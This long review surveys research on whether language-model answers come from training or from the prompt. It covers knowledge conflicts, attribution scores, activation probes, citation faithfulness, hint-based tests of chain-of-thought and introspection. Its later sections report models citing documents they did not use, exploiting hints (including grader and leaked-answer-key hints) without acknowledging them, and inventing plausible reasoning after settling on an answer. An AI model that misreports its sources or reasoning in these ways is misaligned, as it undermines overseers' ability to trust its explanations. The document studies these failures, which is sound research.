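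If the candidate answer matters more than the user's attitude, the same false claim might mislead the model just as much in a retrieved document. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) sets out two ways to test this. In one, the user and an outside source support different wrong answers, which shows whether the model gives the user's claim any special weight. The other varies whether the user can see the model's reply. Hiding the reply should change the model's behavior if it is only trying to please the user, but not if it believes the claim.

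In that study, another model, Llama-3.3-70B, chooses the most plausible wrong option for each question as the false claim. The results should therefore apply better to reasonable mistakes than to absurd ones.

To test whether a good answer depended on a correct hint from the user, remove the hint and ask the neutral question. If the model answers "Canberra" just as often, the hint wasn't needed. If it usually answers "Sydney", the correct answer should be credited to the user's hint. This test doesn't show whether the model would report using the hint.

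### Worked examples in the prompt

Users and developers often put a few solved problems in a prompt before the one they want solved. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that each solved problem can count as a source, so the same methods apply. They cite earlier work that fitted linear models to the effects of including or leaving out particular solved problems, much as ContextCite does with sentences.

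Deleting an example shows that it mattered but not what it contributed. It might have demonstrated a method, or only the layout of an answer. To tell which, we could replace the examples with solved problems on an unrelated subject in the same layout. Say a model solves 40 of 100 problems with no examples, 65 with unrelated examples and 70 with relevant ones. Most of the improvement came from the layout or from having any examples, and at most five points came from the relevant content. With only 100 problems, that five-point difference could be chance.

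## When the model's weights and the prompt contain the same answer

Researchers can test whether a model took its answer from a passage in the prompt by deleting the passage and asking again. If the weights also contain the answer, the model may well repeat it, and the test won't show which source it used the first time. The source is easier to identify when the prompt and the weights contain different answers.

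### When the two sources disagree

A knowledge conflict arises when a document in the prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. Suppose a model normally names Christopher Nolan as the director of *The Dark Knight*. If a document in the prompt names someone else and the model repeats that name, the name almost certainly came from the document.

Studies have produced very different results on whether a model follows its training or the prompt when the two conflict. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compares two of them. Longpre and others found that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time, while Xie and others found that models followed a single contradicting document about 96% of the time. Longpre's group swapped one name for another in existing passages, so the surrounding details still fitted the original answer. Xie's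 group used fluent passages written to support the false answer.

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers had been mixing up three situations: the model simply receives a document, the model has already given its own answer when the document arrives, or the instructions specify which source to use. The study tested five models on 450 factual questions (100 for the third situation), pairing each question with a one-sentence document that gave a false answer. The table shows how often the models adopted that answer.

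| Model | Document alone | After the model had answered | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

When told to use only the document, all five models did so almost every time. Instructions therefore made the largest difference, but the prompts differed in more than one way. The prompt to rely on the model's own knowledge also included a warning that the document might contain errors. The prompt in the middle column included a statement that a new source disagreed, so the earlier answer may not explain the whole drop.

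The models also switched to the document's false answer less often when the subject was popular. After giving its own answer, Llama switched for 84.6% of the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia views and 53.8% of those with the most. But the models had answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly without a document, so in many cases the false answer replaced another wrong answer.

In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2025) reports that facts that change over time or are in dispute were harder to override than facts that never change, and that this difference predicted resistance better than popularity did. Jeripity Venkata looked for a similar effect by counting edits to each subject's entry in Wikidata, a public database, and found none. This null result is weak evidence against Augenstein's, because most of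 the questions concerned stable facts, such as who directed a film, and the counts covered the whole entry, not just the fact being asked about.

Even when the weights and the prompt conflict, the answer alone isn't enough to identify everything that produced it. The document may supply the name, but the instructions largely determine whether the model uses the document.

### When an irrelevant document suppresses an answer

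A document can also change an answer without contradicting it. In *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024) asked six models multiple-choice questions and kept only the facts each model knew. They then asked about those facts again with one to four irrelevant documents in the prompt. They instructed each model to combine the documents with its own knowledge and included "unknown" among the options.

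On one set of factual questions, five of the six models now chose "unknown" between 48% and 81% of the time, while OpenAI's o1 did so 6% of the time. When the researchers told the models to write down what they knew before answering, the rate fell below 5% for all six. The facts were still in the weights, but the documents had kept most of the models from using them.

Jeripity Venkata cites Cheng and colleagues for the claim that models disregard their trained answers in over 60% of cases, across three kinds of knowledge and whether or not the document is relevant. Cheng and colleagues give that figure only for scientific knowledge, and the models did much better on common sense. The models also date from 2024, and offering "unknown" as an option may have encouraged them to choose it. Afendulev and colleagues provide some newer evidence of the same problem. In their experiments, OLMo-3-7B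 failed the entry check on 18–19% of questions paired with an irrelevant fact, mainly because it refused to answer.

This makes ablation results harder to interpret. If deleting the irrelevant document restores the right answer, the document clearly affected the output, even though it supplied no part of any answer.

Some questions require information from both the prompt and the weights. Cheng and colleagues give the example of telling a model that Z-man was born on Earth, then asking the shape of the planet where Z-man was born. The model has to get the birthplace from the prompt and the shape from its weights. On questions of this type about invented organisms, relevant information in the prompt often led to worse answers. Llama 3.1 70B chose "unknown" 24% of the time with no information and 63% of the time with relevant information. The researchers read 200 cases in which adding the information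 had turned a right answer into a wrong one, and in 93.5% of them the model had relied only on the prompt and the answer options.

### When the two sources agree

According to Augenstein, knowledge conflicts are rare in documents that real searches retrieve, and tests with artificial documents make them seem more important than they are. Many of the documents that don't conflict with the model will be irrelevant or contain something new. But a search for a well-known fact will usually find pages that repeat what the model learned in training.

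Researchers have tended to avoid cases where the weights and the prompt contain the same answer. Cheng and colleagues left them out of their main results, partly because it is hard to tell which source the model used. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024) counts a sentence as parametric only if it contains information that the prompt lacks, so anything found in both places counts as contextual. This rule makes the sentences easy to count, but it assumes that the model took the shared information from the prompt.

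An invented example shows why measurement is difficult. The figures are the probability that a model gives the correct answer:

| | Without the passage | With the passage | Effect of the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact not in the weights | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Fact in the weights | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The same passage supports the answer equally well in both rows, but its score falls from 0.85 to 0.02 once the model has learned the fact, or from 2.25 to 0.02 on a logarithmic scale. An irrelevant passage could easily score 0.02 as well.

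The low score correctly measures the passage's effect, but it is misleading when a reader takes it as a measure of how well the passage supports the answer, or when software uses it to decide which citations to keep.

The columns show the effect of the weights. Learning the fact raises the probability by 0.83 when the passage is absent but does not change it when the passage is present. Shapley values would divide the total gain of 0.85 almost equally, with 0.435 for the passage and 0.415 for the weights. But calculating them requires the top row, and measuring that row takes a second model that is identical except that it never learned this fact. A company that has only the finished model can measure only the bottom row.

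### A test with a known training history

In July 2026, Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts and kept the originals for comparison. They tested the models on their benchmark, WMDP-Cyber++, which has 1,987 multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. When the prompt contained no passages, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

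Each question came with six passages, three from the fine-tuning texts and three from a collection the researchers had held back. GPT-4o helped choose relevant passages and joined them into one continuous document, with markers showing where each began. The researchers labelled the fine-tuning passages "in-weight" and the held-back passages "in-context". They then applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

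One test was whether a method ranked the six passages in the same order for the original and fine-tuned models. The measure, rank-biased overlap, gives most weight to the top of the list. For six passages, the version used here is roughly

$$\sum_{d=1}^{6}0.5^{d}A_d,$$

where $A_d$ is the share of the top $d$ passages that the two rankings have in common. Identical rankings score close to 1. The results ranged from 0.34 to 0.56. These are even lower than they look, because two random orderings of six passages would score about 0.31 on average.

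Trinh and colleagues regard this instability as a failure, since a passage that supports the answer still supports it after the model has learned its content. The support does remain, but the passage's effect on the answer can change, as it did in the invented example. A method that measures effects correctly should detect that change.

The rankings could have changed for two other reasons. The six passages overlapped, so several may have been nearly tied from the start. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might also have changed the order somewhat, and measuring that effect would require a third model trained on such text.

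The other test was whether the methods could tell the two kinds of passage apart. Trinh and colleagues used only questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly without passages and the original model got wrong. Attribution methods produce scores, so the researchers added rules to convert these into source labels. For AttriBoT, they labeled a passage in-context if it received at least a sixth of the total positive score, and in-weight otherwise. They reasoned that if removing a relevant passage barely affects the answer, its content is probably already in the model's weights.

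Guessing would have been right half the time. The best result was 0.52, for TokenShapley on Llama 3 8B. Changing the cut-off didn't help, because the scores contained almost no information about which passages the model had trained on.

### What the labels record

A better method probably shouldn't be expected to match these labels, because all six passages were in the prompt and the model could read an "in-weight" passage just as easily as an "in-context" one. The labels show whether the model had seen the text before, but not whether it answered from memory or from the prompt.

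The held-back "in-context" passages may have repeated what the model already knew, because the test included only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without help. It is also unclear whether the "in-weight" passages taught the model the answers. The paper describes the test's questions and answers as drawn from the training data. If the models trained on those pairs directly, they could have learned the answers without the passages.

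Suppose the fine-tuned model is certain of an answer whatever the prompt contains. Exact leave-one-out correctly gives all six passages a score of zero. The conversion rule then labels all six "in-weight", which is right for only three. A perfect measurement of each passage's effect would therefore score 0.50, the same as guessing.

The experiment shows that attribution scores can't detect what a model has already learned. But it is much weaker evidence that the methods misidentified the source of the answers, because nobody knew the true source.

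The same difficulty affects attempts to detect earlier exposure from a model's internal activity. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models' activity with and without a Wikipedia passage in the prompt. The change in activity helped predict whether the passage came from a group the models had supposedly trained on, with AUCs from 0.71 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance). Tests based on the probability the models assigned to the text scored only 0.55 to 0.60.

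However, Yu and colleagues took the "seen" passages from before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018. The models date from around 2024, so they could easily have trained on both groups, and the signal may partly reflect the age of the text. The signal held up when the researchers matched the passages by topic, but collapsed on another benchmark. They also say the method doesn't show which source a particular answer used. Having trained on a document only makes it possible for a model to answer from memory.

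### Examples with only one available source

Brink and colleagues avoided the problem by building examples in which only one source could supply the answer. Each example in their dataset, AttriWiki, starts with a Wikipedia passage and a name that appears in it. If the model could give the name without the passage, GPT-4o mini removed every mention of the name from the passage. If the model couldn't, GPT-4o mini kept the name and removed a different one, so that both kinds of passage were edited the same way. A final sentence then prompted the model for the original name.

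For example, a model that can name the author of *Frankenstein* would be given a passage about the novel that omits Mary Shelley's name and ends "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named". The model would have to recall the name. A passage about an obscure novelist would include the name, and the model would have to copy it. This method produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

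The researchers recorded the models' internal activity and trained probes on it. A probe is a small classifier that reads one property, in this case the source, from a model's activity. The main one calculates

$$p=\sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_{\ell}\alpha_\ell h_\ell+b\Big),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the activity in layer $\ell$, the weights $\alpha_\ell$ determine how much each layer counts, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability that the answer came from memory. Training sets $\alpha$, $w$ and $b$.

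On held-out examples, the probes' macro-$F_1$ scores reached 0.96 for activity at the end of the name. This measure gives the two sources equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier. At the first word the model generated, the main probe scored between 0.91 and 0.92. Some of this success could have come from the passages, since classifiers given only the text scored 0.65 to 0.67. Facts in a model's weights tend to be more widely known, and the wording around them differs from the wording around other facts.

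The probes also worked on two other datasets, with 92% to nearly 100% accuracy. One had questions about a paragraph, excluding facts the model already knew, and the other had questions with no paragraph. A probe that only detected whether there was a paragraph would have done just as well, so Brink and colleagues also paired facts the model knew with random paragraphs. The probe still classed 92% of those answers as coming from memory.

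The researchers then tried paragraphs that contained the answer in an unrelated context. Accuracy fell to 72% for the main probe on Llama 3.1 8B and to 54% for a more complex one. The probes had therefore partly learned to detect whether the answer appeared anywhere in the prompt. The labels are also less certain here, because even an unrelated mention of a name might make the model more likely to answer with it, and the researchers didn't check that every paragraph was irrelevant.

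Prompts that contradict the answer in the model's weights provide a better test, because the output shows which source the model used. On these prompts, the probe scored between 0.77 and 0.81, which was better than an earlier probe trained on such conflicts but well below its own score on AttriWiki. It did especially badly on questions about companies and their products, which were almost absent from its training data. A probe trained on one source at a time is clearly less reliable when both sources are available, even if they disagree.

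### The probe's verdict when both sources fit

Brink and colleagues gave the models questions they could already answer, together with paragraphs that supported the answer. The probe classed 87.1% of the models' answers as contextual. They conclude that models overwhelmingly use the context when both the context and the weights contain the answer.

That may be right, but the 87.1% only reflects how the probe classified the answers. In AttriWiki, the researchers knew the source of each answer because they had removed the alternative. When the weights and the prompt contained different answers, they could infer the source from the answer the model gave. Neither method works when both contain the same answer, so the probe's classifications can't be checked. The probe had also never been trained on examples with two available sources, and it had to assign each answer to one source even if both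 had contributed.

The result rules out the possibility that the probe merely detects facts the model knows, because it would then have classed these answers as coming from memory. But the probe might be detecting the answer's presence in the prompt, whether or not the model used it. It classed only 8% of answers as contextual when the prompt contained random paragraphs, compared with about 28% for Llama when the prompt mentioned the answer in an unrelated context. The answer's presence alone may therefore explain some of the 87.1%, though probably not all of it.

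Brink and colleagues call for people to check the probe's judgments independently. But these people, like the annotators in the MIRAGE tests, could judge only whether a paragraph supports the answer.

### Separate signals for memory and context

In another analysis of internal activity, *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) argue instead that a single scale from memory to context can't describe answers that draw on both. On such a scale, strong signals from both sources may produce the same score as weak signals from both.

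They therefore looked for two directions in the model's activity, one for memory and one for the document. They gave the model the same question and document with instructions to use only the document, only its own knowledge, or both. They then learned one direction along which copying activity from the "own knowledge" run produced the remembered answer, and another along which copying activity from the "document" run produced the document's answer. For a new answer, the strength of the activity along each direction gives two numbers, $p$ for memory and $c$ for context.

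Setting these numbers by hand produced the same answer as giving the corresponding instruction in 83% to 96% of cases, so the directions influence what the model writes. It is less certain that they measure which source a model uses when nobody has told it to prefer one.

Islam and colleagues found that models relied more on context when it conflicted with memory, and more on memory when the two agreed. The second finding seems to contradict Brink and colleagues' 87.1%, although both studies used a version of Llama 3.1 8B. One explanation may be that the datasets with more agreement were largely about common sense, which models recall easily, whereas Brink and colleagues used questions about particular paragraphs. The two methods may also measure different things. We can't tell from these results which is right, because neither study had an independent record of where the answers came from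 when context and memory agreed.

For longer explanations, Islam and colleagues report memory's share of the total, $p/(c+p)$. This loses the size of the two contributions, which is part of what the second direction was supposed to add, since $p=c=2$ and $p=c=0.2$ both give one half. A report on an answer contained in both the weights and the prompt would need to keep both $p$ and $c$.

Afendulev and colleagues found evidence by changing models' internal activity. A model answers "Paris" after reading either a supporting document or an irrelevant one, but its activity differed consistently enough between the two cases for the researchers to extract a direction they could add or subtract. They then tested this direction on prompts where the document contradicted the model's memory, so that a switch between the two would change the answer. Pushing towards memory switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's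 answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's from the document's claim to the remembered one, although the prompt told the models to follow the document. Pushing towards the document switched 85% and 73% the other way.

Random changes of the same size usually switched no more than about 4%, though for OLMo they switched 24% towards the document. So a difference between two ways of reaching the same answer can help determine which source the model follows when the two conflict. But the supporting document made different information available than the irrelevant one did, whether or not the model used it, and Afendulev and colleagues say their experiments don't separate availability from use.

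### What a method would have to measure

The results from WMDP-Cyber++ and AttriWiki are compatible because they concern different questions. AttriWiki shows that a model's internal activity usually distinguishes recalling from copying when only one is possible. WMDP-Cyber++ shows that when a model already knows the answer, the effects of removing passages don't identify which passages it has trained on. Neither measures whether the weights or the prompt produced an answer that both could have supplied.

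To measure what each source can do, a method would need all four probabilities in the invented example. Researchers could get them for invented facts by fine-tuning one copy of a model on a fact and another on unrelated facts, then testing both copies with and without a passage that states the fact. They would report each source's effect alone and its effect when the other is present. In the example, these would be 0.85 and 0.02 for the passage, and 0.83 and zero for the weights. Those pairs show that the answer is overdetermined, which a single score can't do.

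Even with these numbers, researchers couldn't tell which source the model used when it had both. A model that copies whenever it can and recalls only when there is nothing to copy could produce the same table as a model that does the reverse. To tell them apart, researchers would have to interfere with copying or recall inside the model while both sources remained available. They would also have to check whether the other process took over, since the model might still give the answer even if it had been relying on the process they blocked.

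A probe for such cases needs examples in which the training text and the prompt give the same answer in different forms. Suppose the training text puts a village 5 kilometres from the coast and a passage in the prompt puts it 5,000 metres away. A model that answers in metres probably took at least the wording from the passage, and researchers could check whether the probe also identifies the passage as the source. The check would be imperfect, because the model might recall the distance from training and copy only the unit from the passage.

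An airline that runs a chatbot may not need to go this far, because it mainly needs to know whether the answer will change when the policy page does. Its staff can put a different deadline in a test copy of the page, keep the chatbot's usual instructions, and ask the question again. The page and the weights now disagree, so the answer shows which one the model follows. This doesn't prove that the earlier answer came from the page, since a contradiction may change how the model uses its sources.

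## Whether a model can say where its answer came from

Asking the model would be the simplest way to find an answer's source, but its reports need testing too, because it generates them in the same way as any other text. Chatbots already report on their sources by attaching citations, writing out reasoning before answering, and replying when a user asks "How did you know that?"

Suppose an airline's chatbot says the refund limit is 30 days. If it cites the refund policy, the citation is a true report only if the policy gives that limit and the model got the limit from there. If it writes out its reasoning, those steps must have led to the answer, with nothing important left out. If it replies "I remember that from my training", the reply must describe what happened inside the model. The model must also have been disposed to reply differently if it had read the limit on the policy page, because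 otherwise the reply would be right only by luck.

### Citing a document the model didn't use

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped produce the statement. A model that already knows Germany's capital could take "Berlin" from a document and cite that document. It could also recall the answer from memory and then cite a document that matches, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation.

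A model can cite a passage it didn't use without intending to deceive. When it adds a citation, its own sentence is already in the context, and a likely next token is the number of a passage that shares words with that sentence. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) suggests how the model might find that passage. Even when a model answered from memory, one of its attention heads focused on the place where the passage gave an answer. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) mentions a study by van Dort and Heuss, which found that in an 8-billion-parameter model, citing ran in parallel with answering and relied on shallow cues.

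Wallat and colleagues tested whether a model tends to cite documents whose wording matches its answer. They took a short phrase from an answer by Cohere's Command R+, added it to a different document and asked the question again. When the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else.

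The 55% is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model would have cited those documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, measured that baseline in a similar experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They planted words in passages that the model had already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited 79–90% of these passages somewhere in its new answer, compared with all of them when no words were planted.

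For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited, the control rate was zero, so the planted words caused the new citations. The model followed the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set of web questions. Khan and Bhuyan summarise the Wikipedia results as one in seven, but the rate on the third set is closer to one in eleven.

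They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Two had about the same rate of misplaced citations as the original, and the third was slightly worse. The experiment found no sign that learning to answer correctly teaches a model to cite faithfully, though it could have missed a change smaller than about seven percentage points.

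Adding words to a document can make a model cite it for a bad reason, but this doesn't show that the model answered from memory. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and the model cited that summary instead. The model may still have taken the answer from the Ledger article. The altered summary also mentioned the Joker, so the added words made it look like weak evidence for the claim.

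### Changing the fact in the documents

Abbas and colleagues changed a fact, usually a date, everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked again. If the model gave the new value, they classed the answer as contextual. If it kept the old one, which was no longer in the prompt, they classed it as coming from memory. Here are the results for the four larger models they tested:

| Model | Answers from memory | Cited, when from memory | Cited, when from the passages |
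|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Readers could therefore infer almost nothing from a citation about whether the model had used the passages. In the first measurements, the researchers hadn't changed the passages' titles, so a model could still read "2016" in a heading. Correcting this roughly halved the rates.

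The rates also depend on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when the new date was 2 to 5 years off, and 16.3% of the time when it was 120 to 200 years off. A model may well use a passage until the passage becomes absurd. Qwen2.5-7B could also produce 220 of the original values without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of them. With the unaltered passages, some of those 191 answers may have come from memory. As with other tests that rely on a contradiction, the rate may differ in ordinary use.

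Most citation-checking software tests whether the cited passage supports the claim. In this experiment, such a checker was no better than chance at identifying answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model picking a citation that agrees with the answer it remembers. That is a good reason to expect the method to fail on ordinary documents, but it can't explain this result, because the researchers had removed the original value from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory matched the passage it cited, so a good checker should have detected them.

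In about a quarter of cases, Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, gave the passage's value, stated the value it remembered and said the passage seemed wrong. The other five models combined did this only six times. This kind of answer is more useful because it informs the reader about both sources, though the model had a contradiction to prompt it.

### Citing the model's own knowledge

Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave out the citation. Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried the first option in *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation*. In one example, a user asks for the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. The model cites a document to show that the treaty was signed in the Netherlands, then writes its own reference stating that the capital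 is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8.

To teach models to state their confidence, Shen and colleagues had each model write several passages from memory and used the share containing the right answer as the target confidence score. For Llama 3.1 8B, on questions where the model knew the answer and the documents also contained it, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.10 with this method and 0.12 with prompting alone.

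The model's references to its own knowledge supported its statements 86% of the time, compared with 68% for its references to documents. Shen and colleagues take this kind of pattern as a sign that models cite their own knowledge more faithfully. But the model writes the references to its own knowledge itself, so it can easily make them match its statements, and neither figure shows which source it used.

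A better test uses questions that the documents could answer but the model couldn't. If a reference supposedly from memory contains the answer, the model has probably reworded a document instead. This happened for about 14% of such references from the prompted 8B model and 5% after training. For the 70B model, training only reduced the rate from 11.1% to 10.5%. The researchers didn't penalise this rewording during training, because a clear paraphrase can help the reader.

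### Naming the training document

A reference such as "my own knowledge" doesn't identify the text a model learned from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a 1.1-billion-parameter model to name that text. They wrote 100,000 documents from facts about invented people, gave each document an identifier, and continued the model's pretraining on them. They then used half the documents to train the model to answer questions and add the right identifier, and tested it on the other half.

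Placing the identifier once at the end of a document didn't work, probably because the model associated it with the whole document rather than with each fact. Repeating it after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of questions correctly, and for those answers its first choice of identifier was right 47.3% of the time, far better than chance with about 100,000 identifiers to choose from. Another method put the identifier only at the end and had the model recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier.

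The method had limitations. Repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model also needed to see each document several times with its sentences in different orders. Each invented fact appeared in only one document, so the document that supported an answer was also the one the model had learned it from.

Real documents proved much harder. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, applied the repeated-identifier method to Qwen2.5-7B. Only 2.5% of the model's citations were right, both on questions about scientific papers and on questions about fictional documents written after its original training. Their own method adds synthetic questions and answers that restate each document's facts and name the document. This raised accuracy to 32.6% for the scientific papers and 24.4% for the fictional documents,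 but it needed about seven times as much synthetic text as original text.

For comparison, 23% of GPT-4.1's citations supported its claims on Wikipedia questions, where the title is often just the name of the subject. The figure was zero on questions about web pages, but this was not a fair test because a language model had made up titles for pages that lacked good ones.

The fictional documents are the best test of whether a model can name its source, because the model may have learned a Wikipedia fact from other pages before the new training attached a title to it.

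### Reasoning that leaves out a hint

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) gives three conditions that a model's written reasoning must meet to explain its answer. The reasoning must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the reasoning must change the answer.

Researchers usually test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves anything out by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a wrong option, and keep the cases where the model switches to that option. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2023, Turpin and others used this approach to show that models could follow a suggested answer while giving unrelated reasons.

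The best-known test of models trained to reason at length is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and others at Anthropic (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in this test Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

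Young repeated the test on 12 open models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged that the answer depended on the hint. The average was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of hint mattered a lot:

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
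| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

These figures don't show that models have become more open since Chen's study. DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 74.8% in Young's study, almost twice its rate in Chen's, and Young's hints were more explicit. The rates also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. A second method, which began by searching for telltale words, put acknowledgement of the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%, but a model can mention the professor and still present its conclusion as independent.

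Some of the unacknowledged hints may not have changed the answer. Young compared one run with the hint to one run without it, and a model can switch answers for other reasons. Another kind of hint, which only moved the wrong option to the top of the list, preceded a switch in 186 of nearly 6,000 runs. If chance alone produced that many switches, it could account for more than a quarter of the 650 cases in the first row, but only about 6% of the 3,232 in the last row.

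Users who see only the final answer learn much less. By a rough keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this gap as systematic suppression, but a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short and may give no reasons.

All these hints pointed to wrong answers, so a result that Young cites from Cornish and Rogers is more relevant to good answers. They tested DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, and it acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If this holds more widely, a model is least likely to mention outside help when that help produced the right answer.

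### Reasoning written after the answer

A model's reasoning can also mislead when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and others, who found models answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" Each answer may come with plausible reasons, but at least one set must be wrong.

In other cases, the model seems to reach its answer before it writes out the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study in which probes of models' internal activity showed that they settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) recounts a similar result from Anthropic, which traced the computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model sometimes made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given.

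The same review, however, describes evidence that answers depend more on the written steps when a problem needs more computation and when developers have trained the model to reason. A model that can't do a long calculation in one go has to store intermediate results somewhere, so the reasoning for a hard problem may be better evidence of how the model got the answer than the reasoning for "What is the capital of Texas?"

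### Asking "How did you know that?"

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method (add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens) instead of the two paths they had traced in the model. Claude's training text is full of people explaining addition that way, and it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to add.

A correct description wouldn't have been enough either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes four conditions for real introspection:

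- The report is accurate.
- It depends on the internal state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- The model hasn't simply inferred the state from its own earlier output.
- The model has registered the state internally, and isn't just expressing it directly in words.

A model that describes itself as a transformer, the usual design for language models, meets the first condition but may fail the second, because it could have learned the description in training.

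To test the second condition, researchers have to change the internal state themselves. Lindsey (2025) did this by injecting concepts. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey added the activity pattern for writing in capital letters to a model's activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials the model could describe the concept, in this case as something overly intense and high-volume. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) adds that production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection.

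Sceptics reply that a model may notice only that something is wrong. The same paper cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their internal activity from a change to their input. But *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that, under some prompts, a model's answers carried information about which concept researchers had injected. They injected it during the first part of a conversation and stopped before asking about it. The text was identical with and without the injection, so the information must have come from the model's internal states.

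Other experiments show how easily such reports fail. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), researchers induced a state associated with pain in a model. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it in the model's activity. They could train the model to name the state correctly every time. Without that training, it reported the state no more often than in control runs, except in one case where the rate was 2.2 percentage points higher.

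*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests whether models that process images can tell an injected concept from something in the picture. When the prompt included a real image, the models often reported the injected concept as visible. When the researchers replaced the image's internal representation with that of a plain grey image early enough in the network, the models could again report the concept as a thought. They had the information but had attributed it to the wrong source.

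There is also indirect evidence on both sides. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which Binder and others trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information its behaviour alone didn't reveal. But Song and others found that models' judgments about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

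None of this establishes that a model can report whether it recalled "30 days" or read it. There may be a difference for it to report, since probes can usually tell recall from copying when only one is possible. But those cases would be a poor test of the model's own report, because anyone could identify the source by checking whether the answer appears in the prompt. As in Binder's experiment, the model would have to do better than an observer who sees only the conversation. The test would therefore need overdetermined answers, which the model could have either recalled or read, and researchers don't yet have a record of the true source of those answers to check the model's report against.

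## What new discoveries show about a model's ability

If nobody had an answer before a model produced it, the model can't have memorised it or copied it from a web page. Discoveries therefore look like strong evidence of ability. Tests with new questions rely on the same reasoning, but the person who wrote each question already knew the answer, so the answer could leak.

The argument has four steps:

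1. To recall an answer, a model needs training text that contained it.
2. To copy an answer, a model needs it in the context.
3. Nobody had put this answer anywhere that could reach the model.
4. Therefore the model neither recalled nor copied the whole answer.

The conclusion applies only to the answer as a whole. Most of its parts may have come from published work, through training or through papers the model retrieved, and a person may have supplied the decisive idea during the conversation.

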